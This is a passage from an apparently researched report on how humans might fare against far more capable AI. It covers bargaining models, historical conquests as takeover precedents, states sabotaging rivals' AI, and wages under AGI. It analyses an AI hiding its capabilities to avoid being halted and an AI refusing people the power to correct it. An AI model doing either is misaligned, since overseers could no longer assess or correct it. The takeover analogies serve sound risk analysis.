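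He also doubts that norms would protect anyone. In his view, human societies are stable because about 99% of people care what those they respect think of them, and they punish the few who don't. AI systems without that motive would need rules backed by force, and nobody could rely on whoever enforced them. Barnett answers that people keep to norms mainly because breaking them usually fails, and that societies change their rules when cheating starts to work. Both explanations are plausible for people, but Barnett's depends on someone being able to notice cheating and stop it. People might be unable to do either if the cheats were much more capable AI systems.

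Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get all it wants without touching what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI can harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and food. Farmers took most of hunter-gatherers' land without needing to hate them. Mohseni adds that people may want the power to correct an AI. Even an AI with modest goals would have a reason to refuse them that power unless it cared about them, and the reason gets stronger as correction becomes more effective.

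### Where the authors disagree

| Author | People's position once AI is far stronger | Standard of success | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni | They have little to sell and little power to do damage | Better off than before AI | Failure, unless the AI cares about people |
| Thompson | They still produce something the AI wants | Avoiding total plunder | Success, if punishment, flight or patience works |
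| Hanson | They live on property under a law that robots also use among themselves | A long and comfortable retirement | Success, if everyone uses the same law |
| Barnett | They have little to offer but are not in the way | No worse off than without AI | Probably success |
| Byrnes | They own things that AI systems can use | Survival | Failure, unless AI systems are friendly or someone can restrain them |

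Mohseni and Thompson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They start from different premises about whether the AI still wants what people produce, and they apply different standards. Both conclusions could be true of the same population. In the earlier example, people who kept a twentieth of the resources would avoid total plunder but have only 62% of their former welfare.

Barnett and Byrnes agree that people will have little to offer, but they disagree about whether AI systems would still want what people own. That depends largely on whether the systems' goals are insatiable, which nobody has shown either way. Mohseni and Hanson both assume that people will no longer be needed, but they disagree about the conclusion, since only Hanson thinks law could take the place of alignment.

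### Agreeing terms early

If people expect a worse deal later, they may try to halt the development of more independent AI while they still can. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, such a halt often hurts both sides, because AI could have made both richer. These wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the later situations he tried when the AI gave human welfare no weight. They occurred in 86% when the weight was 0.8, because people already had a good deal that they were more reluctant to risk. They disappeared only when the weight was close to 1.

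A binding promise from the AI would prevent them, but someone has to build a way to enforce it. Mohseni argues that people should build it while they can still stop the transition, since any later arrangement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

People also have to know when to stop. If they halt every system that tests show to be highly capable, a capable system does better by hiding its abilities. Suppose it values its continued operation at 100 and has a 30% chance of being found out. It will then hide its abilities as long as the other drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 70. An aligned system that values continuing would do the same, so concealment would not prove that a system was hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and recommends that governments also track how much of the labor, chips and power behind AI still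 depends on people.

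## What happened when much stronger societies met weaker ones

Thompson expects a selfish AI to hold back, partly because rulers in the past taxed their subjects instead of robbing them and villagers traded with bandits. Writers who expect worse usually cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico or the fate of Native Americans. All these cases are real, so anyone can support almost any forecast by picking the right cases. The remedy is to choose a reference class, the set of past cases behind a forecast, before looking at how the cases turned out.

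### Settlers who could buy land or take it

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why settlers in North America bought some Native American land and took the rest by force. The American Conservative explains that, in their model, the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons on one side made fighting more likely, while clear land rights that other tribes recognized made a deal more likely.

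According to a newspaper summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties between the United States and Native American tribes far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War they rose sharply while treaties stopped. Congress formally ended treaty-making with the tribes in 1871.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army, because it altered who paid for war. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, who can buy it for 50 or seize it in a fight that costs 80. If they do their own fighting, they gain 50 by buying and 20 by fighting, so they buy. If distant taxpayers bear 60 of the cost, the settlers gain 80 by fighting, so they lobby for war. Professional soldiers may also want war, since it brings them promotion.

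Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, studied the Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy who had no army to call on. The Acadians lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. Both peoples made decisions by consensus, so the few who might have gained from a war could not shift its burdens onto everyone else. They also had less to fight about, because the Acadians farmed mostly tidal marshes they had drained themselves. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawks.

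The timing fits the army explanation less well. Reason's source dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay, dates it to 1865. But International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830, before either date. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the officer corps, the army also policed white settlers more often than it fought Native Americans from the early 1820s to 1846. So an army reduces the burden of war on settlers only if the government lets them use it.

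A treaty was not necessarily a fair trade, either. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away their nation's eastern lands against the wishes of its government. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to move west, and thousands died. A count of treaties and battles would include the treaty but leave out the forced removal and the deaths.

*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) used software to rank about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 by how harsh their terms were. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992) likewise concluded that the US government used its military superiority to pay less for land.

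*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models how this could happen. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous people choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and war follows if the Indigenous people refuse. The early violence, which includes threats and driving away game, lowers the price that the weaker side will accept. In Fearon's terms, the stronger side worsens its opponent's disagreement point before bargaining begins. Outside activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price in the model.

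Spirling found that the institutional change of 1871 made little difference to the terms, and infers that particular institutions do little for a weak party facing overwhelming power. This counts against Hanson's hope that law could protect people who have lost their leverage. Hanson could reply that treaties were separate rules for Native Americans, and that he meant the law the strong use among themselves. But that law didn't protect the Cherokees either. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory, and the removal went ahead anyway.

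### Bandits who left and bandits who stayed

Settlers mostly wanted Native Americans' land. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studied a case where the stronger side wanted goods that the weaker side had yet to produce. In the later nineteenth century, caravans travelled inland from the Angolan coast to collect ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast after a raid, while the villagers could neither avoid nor catch them.

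The villagers kept little in stock and got the caravans to give them credit. A caravan had to pay first and then wait, sometimes for years, for rubber that was still in the forest. Villagers asked for things like tobacco and alcohol, which they could use up before anyone could take them back. A caravan waiting for its rubber also had a reason to protect its debtors from other caravans.

Villages that held their wealth in cattle or slaves could not hide it so easily, and they charged visiting traders tribute. Suppose a raid is worth 60 to a caravan, while trade is worth 100 but only later. A patient caravan that values that later 100 at 90 today will pay up to 30 for permission to trade, but one that values it at 50 will raid. If three caravans in four are patient, tribute from those three can cover a loss of up to 90 when the fourth raids.

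Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders, so the villagers' view is largely missing. The reports rarely mention this kind of credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, but often mention it in the second. Leeson thinks this is because credit could not protect people from caravans that had come to seize them. Credit would also do little to protect land or power stations that an AI wanted, because those already exist and could be seized.

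Credit worked partly because the caravans soon had to leave. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908, his agents stayed and took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber. Villagers could gain little by threatening to stop producing, because the occupiers could punish anyone who stopped.

Mancur Olson, from whom Thompson took his argument about taxation, was more hopeful about occupiers. In a 1993 article, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, he argued that people may prefer a "stationary bandit" to roving ones. His example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who suppressed other thieves. A roving bandit takes everything because the next one will take whatever he leaves, while a stationary bandit gains by keeping order and leaving people a reason to work.

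Even in theory, though, the ruler may leave villagers with little. Suppose they would produce 100 units without taxes and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. To maximize revenue, the ruler sets the rate at 50%. Output falls to 50, he takes 25, and the villagers keep 25 instead of 100. He also has reason to show this restraint only if he expects to stay in power. Some warlords in Sichuan collected land taxes decades in advance, probably because they doubted they would be there to collect them later.

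### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

The most frequently cited precedents for a sudden AI takeover come from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to argue that a small group can take over a large region without first being stronger than everyone else there combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532 and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, that November. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515.

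Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed. However, historians have corrected the popular story that a few Europeans defeated empires by themselves. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall gives much of the credit to disease and divisions among Indigenous peoples, alongside steel weapons. Camilla Townsend, another historian of Mexico, gives technology more weight.

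**Weapons.** The Spanish had steel swords, armor, horses and cannon, which helped them greatly in open battle. These alone were not enough to defeat the Aztecs, who drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520 and killed hundreds of his men.

**Local allies.** Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs. By Kokotajlo's figures, he returned for the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of the army or less. Pizarro gained many allies among peoples who resented Inca rule.

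Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, the year after Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan, so it cannot explain how he got in. But it killed the ruler who had driven him out and weakened the city before the siege.

**Political division.** Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother when Pizarro arrived. An epidemic, perhaps smallpox, may have started that war by killing the previous emperor. If so, historians cannot neatly separate how much disease and political division each contributed to the Spanish victory.

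The Portuguese case helps separate the causes, because disease did not devastate the people around the Indian Ocean. Portugal used heavily armed ships to take harbours, often with help from the rulers' local rivals, but it won no inland empire comparable to Spain's in Mexico or Peru. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese at Tunmen in 1521, the same year that Tenochtitlan fell. The contrast suggests that disease did much to turn military victories into lasting rule over a continent, though it may also reflect Portugal's greater interest in controlling trade than in ruling territory.

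All three of Kokotajlo's examples are successes. They are enough to support his main claim, that a small group can sometimes take over, but the Spanish also failed elsewhere. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico. In southern Chile the Mapuche stopped the Spanish advance and kept much of their land until the 1880s. To estimate how often small groups succeed, one would have to count every expedition of similar size, including little-known ones.

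The Spanish later broke their treaties with their Indigenous allies and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala kept some privileges but could no longer enforce them. People who helped an AI against their rivals might face the same commitment problem once the AI had won.

### States that kept or recovered their independence

The United States used warships to press Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the treaties that followed took away Japan's control over its tariffs and its power to try many foreigners. After 1868, a new government copied foreign factories, schools and armies. Japan regained the power to try these foreigners in 1899 and full control of its tariffs in 1911.

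Siam, now Thailand, gave up large territories to France and Britain but kept its core, partly because the two empires wanted a buffer between them. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from several European suppliers, including Italy, and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Italy occupied the country in 1936, and British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out five years later.

These governments had time to learn, could buy or copy what made their opponents strong, and could exploit rivalries between them. But other states with some of the same advantages lost their independence. Hawaii had a constitution and foreign recognition of its independence, yet American and European residents overthrew its queen in 1893 while US troops were ashore, and the United States annexed it in 1898. Korea also attempted reforms, and Japan annexed it in 1910.

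### What would have to match

A historical case is evidence about AI only if the conditions that produced its outcome would also hold between people and AI. Four conditions matter most.

| Case | Need for the weaker side's labor | Competition for the same resources | Speed of the power shift | Part played by biology | Evidence about AI if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US settlers and Native Americans | Low in farming areas | High, over land | Decades | Epidemics weakened one side | AI wants people's land or energy and not their work |
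| Caravans in west central Africa | High | Low, since villagers sold the goods | Guns gave caravans a lasting lead | Small | AI needs goods that people have yet to produce |
| Stationary bandits | High | Over shares of output | Slow, once the ruler is secure | Small | AI expects to rule for long and cannot replace people's work |
| Mexico and Peru | High, in mines and fields | High, over tribute and rule | A few years | Epidemics weakened one side | AI can recruit human allies and people are weakened or divided |
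| Indian Ocean ports | High, from merchants and sailors | High, over trade | About a decade | Small | AI can seize key facilities and not whole countries |
| Japan, Siam and Ethiopia | Moderate | Varied | Decades | Small | People have time to copy AI's advantages or can exploit rivalries |

The need for labor probably explains more of the difference between these outcomes than the gap in strength does. Spain wanted workers as well as land and ruled Indigenous communities that survived in large numbers, while US settlers wanted farmland and pushed Native Americans off it. But Spanish officials also forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines of Potosí. An AI that still needed human labor would have a reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily to treat them well.

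Because both sides were human, Ethiopia could buy the rifles that gave the invading army its main advantage and use them equally well. People cannot acquire the ability to think at machine speed, though they might control AI systems of their own. Epidemics helped the Spanish without anyone planning them. An AI could gain the same advantage only by releasing a disease deliberately, so smallpox is better evidence of how vulnerable people are than of what an AI would do.

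If AI systems do come to want what people have, the historical record suggests that outright extermination is less likely than a series of deals, with violence before and between them, in which people give up a little more each time. The stronger side tends to break its promises once it no longer needs what it received in return. Conquerors also find allies among the people they conquer, so a forecast that treats humanity as one united side probably overestimates people's ability to resist.

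History offers much less guidance about a power shift that takes weeks, or about an opponent that can do every kind of work itself. Even settlers who wanted only land traded with their neighbours for furs and food. These cases also can't show whether an AI would want to take anything from people. The Aztecs did not build or train the Spanish, and they could not test what Cortés wanted before he landed.

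## Whether states would fight one another over the lead in AI

A singularity could lead to war between people even if every AI system did exactly what its owners told it to. Suppose American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese government comes to believe that the next American systems will let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons. The US president promises never to do so, but nobody could enforce that promise once the United States had those systems. This commitment problem gives China a reason to attack while it still can.

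For that reason to be strong, four things have to be true:

- The lead is decisive, meaning that the state behind could no longer defend itself.
- That state sees the lead coming in time to act.
- An attack would delay the leader long enough to matter.
- No inspection or sharing deal would remove the danger more cheaply.

The list leaves out retaliation, which may matter more than anything on it when both states have nuclear weapons. Suppose Beijing thinks the United States has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that missile strikes on data centres would have a 40% chance of preventing it. The strikes would then cut the risk of American domination by 20 percentage points. If they also carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, they would be worthwhile only if domination were more than half as bad as nuclear war. A cyberattack might be only half as likely to work but carry a 1% risk of nuclear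 war, so it would be worthwhile if domination were more than a tenth as bad as nuclear war. States are therefore much more likely to sabotage a rival's AI than to bomb it.

### Would a lead be decisive?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could use AI-designed cyberweapons or drones to subdue rivals that still had working nuclear weapons. It would need a "strategic monopoly" to neutralise those weapons as well, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile, and so leave a nuclear power unable to defend itself.

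Destroying a rival's whole nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack would be very hard. A state with 600 warheads that lost 95% of them would still have 30. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that governments can keep nuclear command systems off any outside network, and he expects that dozens of warheads might survive even exotic attacks. Fearon, whose model of war explains the commitment problem, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The lead in AI also might not last, because a rival could steal the leading model, although China would have fewer chips to run it on.

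But governments act on what they fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A rival may also fear that the leading state will lose control of its system. The leading state's good intentions would not reassure the rival then, because a misaligned superintelligence built in California would threaten China as much as the United States.

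### Would rivals see it coming?

Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the model running inside it. Delaney still expects Chinese spies to learn much of what happens in American AI companies, and he thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give China time to react. But he also says many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Even with accurate reports, they might not draw the conclusion that would justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers elsewhere may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely for as long as they did so.

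The United States misjudged a similar race in the 1940s. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably get its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

AI also has no equivalent of a missile launch, after which a government knows it must act immediately. The United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time, without giving China a clear reason to intervene on a particular day. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably intrude more if it knew nobody would ever shoot.

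### Would an attack work?

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it ran work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Data centres are hard to hide, as a technology professor notes in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), and their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

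In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites in both countries were still offline by mid-September.

These attacks show that a country under fire can put data centres out of action for months. They are weak evidence that a state would start a war to slow a rival's AI, because Iran was already at war and gave a different reason. The damage was also local, and AP reported that Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. Moving would be harder for a company training a frontier model, which needs a very large number of chips in one place, or in a few places with fast connections. But missiles would not erase copies of the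 model stored elsewhere, or what the researchers know.

An attack must also change the gap between the two countries. If the United States is twelve months ahead and a Chinese attack sets it back eight, its lead shrinks to four. If it then retaliates and sets China back eight months as well, its lead returns to twelve months, and both sides have lost their data centres without gaining anything. The attacker gains only if its own AI industry is harder to hit, or if the pause gives the two governments time to agree on something.

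Covert sabotage has a mixed record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three nuclear precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but it was far from building one anyway. Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

### What governments did about nuclear rivals

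On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Iraq would use it to make bombs, and he wanted to strike before it contained radioactive fuel. The reactor never ran, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme took a slower technical route, yet Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it a decade later. A strike on American data centres could similarly persuade the US government to turn commercial AI development into a secret military project.

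The United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union and decided against it. A 1949 military study found that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. In 1950 a policy review, NSC-68, rejected preventive war on practical and moral grounds.

American officials gave more serious thought to attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much and that an attack would probably only delay it. That September President Johnson and his advisers decided not to attack without provocation, and China tested its first bomb a month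 later.

A forecaster who considers only Osirak will overestimate the danger. Israel had one building to destroy, and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The United States held back twice, although neither rival could yet have destroyed it. An attack on American or Chinese AI would be far riskier than an attack in any of these cases, since both countries have nuclear weapons. But in 1964 American officials thought they could live with a Chinese bomb, whereas leaders in Beijing or Washington might accept much greater risks if they became convinced that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power.

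### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think fear of attack could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tries to build superintelligence alone, its rivals sabotage the attempt. Since every state expects this, none makes a serious attempt. Rivals would begin with the mildest measures and go further only if those failed:

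1. They spy on the project to learn what to target.
2. They sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. They attack openly by computer, shutting down cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. They strike data centres with missiles or other weapons.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already in this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building one on the surface, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. To keep a clash limited, they want states to put data centres far from cities, make clear in advance how they would escalate, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

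Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own rough probabilities. China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%). If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%). If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, since 80% for each claim would give 51% and 50% would give 12.5%. The remaining 75% includes futures in which China never feels threatened or is too cautious to act, so it is not the probability of war.

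Nuclear deterrence is simpler than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) because a government need only threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it must be willing to attack first, based on its judgement of a rival's research. That leaves more room for error. For example, engineers who find a failed cooling system may not know whether a rival wants to delay one training run or is preparing for war.

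MAIM also depends on weak computer security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want companies to avoid the strongest possible security. But a company that a foreign government can break into is also easier for criminals to steal from, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Their plan would need defences that stop thieves but not states, and AI is making skilled hacking available to more people.

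Other strategists want to reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand shocks on the way to AGI, whichever country leads. If a rival's AI cannot easily cripple a country, that country has less reason to strike before the rival finishes building it. But resilience would do little against an AI that could neutralise a nuclear arsenal.

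### Could a deal hold?

In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs. It wanted inspections working before it gave them up, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared being vulnerable if it moved first, and the plan failed.

An AI agreement would face the same difficulty over who moves first, and it would also need inspectors who can tell what an AI model is for without stealing it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that examine a company's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. Even good inspection may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the race and finds that verification slows development but adds instability near the end, when one side could break out. The model also shows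 that fear of catastrophe need not produce restraint, because holding back does not protect a state if a rival's disaster would destroy it whether or not it raced.

Delaney considers a promise built into the technology. The United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacked this rule. This would address the commitment problem directly, but he doubts that the United States would restrict itself so tightly. China would also need proof that no other version of the AI existed.

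The two governments have agreed to more modest steps. In September 2026 they announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

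Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account that Rediff quotes says only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. According to the Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in Veja, Trump said on the same trip that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and the details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

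The incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would urgently need to know whether the US government had sent them. Keeping people in charge of military decisions would give leaders time to ask. But nothing announced limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's data centres, so the fear of a decisive lead remains. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington can call such rules a precaution, but Beijing may see them as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

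A war is probably more likely to start over Taiwan than with a sudden peacetime raid on data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish once American and Chinese forces were fighting. Iran's attacks on Amazon, for example, came during a war that had begun over other things.

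## What happens to wages and property when machines can do all work

Most people could lose their income even if no state goes to war over AI and every AI system obeys its owner. Most households live on wages, and employers pay wages only for work that a machine cannot do more cheaply.

### The most a worker can earn

Economists who study automation treat production as a list of tasks. A hospital, for example, needs people or machines to read scans, schedule operations, lift patients and reassure families. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) assumes that people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. That level rises as computing power grows. The tasks also depend on one another, so reading more scans helps little if nobody can perform the operations.

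Once a machine can do a task, nobody will pay a person more for it than the machine costs. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour, and a system that does the same work costs $2 an hour this year, with the cost halving every year.

| Year | Cost of the machine per hour | Most the bookkeeper can earn in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $2,000 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $1,000 |
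| 5 | $0.06 | $125 |
| 10 | $0.002 | $4 |

AI that can only keep books lowers the pay for bookkeeping, but it doesn't necessarily lower wages in general, because bookkeepers can move to work that machines cannot do. Under full AGI, they no longer have that option because machines can do all work.

The cost in the table has to be the price a firm would have to pay for the machine. If there are enough chips for only 1,000 automated bookkeepers and firms want 100,000, the owners of the chips can charge almost $20 an hour. Human bookkeepers then keep most of their pay until companies build more chips.

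A falling wage may also buy more than it seems to. If machines make most of what the bookkeeper buys, those prices might halve each year too, and $125 in year 5 would buy as much as $4,000 did at the start. But cheaper computing does not create more land. If the rent on the land under her home stays at $1,000 a year, it takes a quarter of her pay at the start and all of it by year 2.

### Why wages can rise first and collapse later

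Automation can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Their formula gives these wages, measured against the wage with no automation:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
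| 91% or more | 1.0 |

At first, each newly automated task frees workers for the tasks only people can do. Those tasks become more valuable because machines produce plenty of everything else. Eventually so few of them remain that workers crowd into them and drive down the pay. Once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, some people have to take work that machines also do, and everyone earns what a machine earns. An economist who saw wages rise through the first 80% of automation could not have predicted this fall from the wage data. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages will stay high after AGI.

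The table holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and extra machines raise the value of the work that still needs people, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, where tasks never run out, faster automation speeds up wage growth until machines are taking over about 9% of the remaining human-only tasks each year. Above that rate wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse. The exact thresholds depend on assumptions about saving and productivity, but in any economy like this one, automation starts to hurt workers at some speed.

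They simulate four paths:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output and wages both grow by about 2% a year.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. Output goes on to grow by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over most tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

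The starting values in these simulations imply that a collapse leaves the wage about 64% below where it began. Scarce land or minerals worsen the outlook. If they earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But if AI also automates research, making everything more productive, wages can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not model both effects together, and they expect scarce resources to slow growth eventually.

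### Why the labor share tends to zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live performance or crafts, can stay at its present scale without holding growth back. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, because any part of it left to a fixed number of people would halt growth. If all work is of this kind, output eventually becomes a simple sum:

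output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human work)

Here A is the output that one unit of computing produces. A worker whose job would take five units of computing to replicate earns 5A. If replacing all workers would take 100 units, they receive half of all income when machines supply another 100 units, and 1% when machines supply 9,900. Their pay is the same in both cases. The labor share tends to zero only because computing grows without limit while the amount needed to replace all workers stays fixed.

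Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. It would take less time if AI systems learned to do human work with less computing than a brain uses. Restrepo assumes that such savings eventually stop. If they never did, the pay of a worker who competes with machines would itself tend to zero.

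Workers' share of income can fall while their total wages rise, though people often confuse the two. If the labor share falls from 60% to 5% while output grows from 100 to 1,000, total wages fall from 60 to 50, or by one sixth. With a final share of 6%, they would not change. If output grew to 2,000 instead, total wages at a 5% share would rise to 100, two thirds higher than before. A forecast that the labor share will collapse is therefore not enough to predict poverty without a forecast of output.

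Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so the AI economy has to pay them at least as much in total to attract them. This doesn't rule out Korinek and Suh's 64% fall, because their workers start out with plenty of ordinary machinery. Automation roughly triples what that machinery earns, so a zone without AI could no longer afford it. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when other inputs are scarce, though he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. Even where the proof holds, it covers only total wages, so a surgeon could lose most of her pay while a gardener earned more.

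### Arguments that wages will hold up

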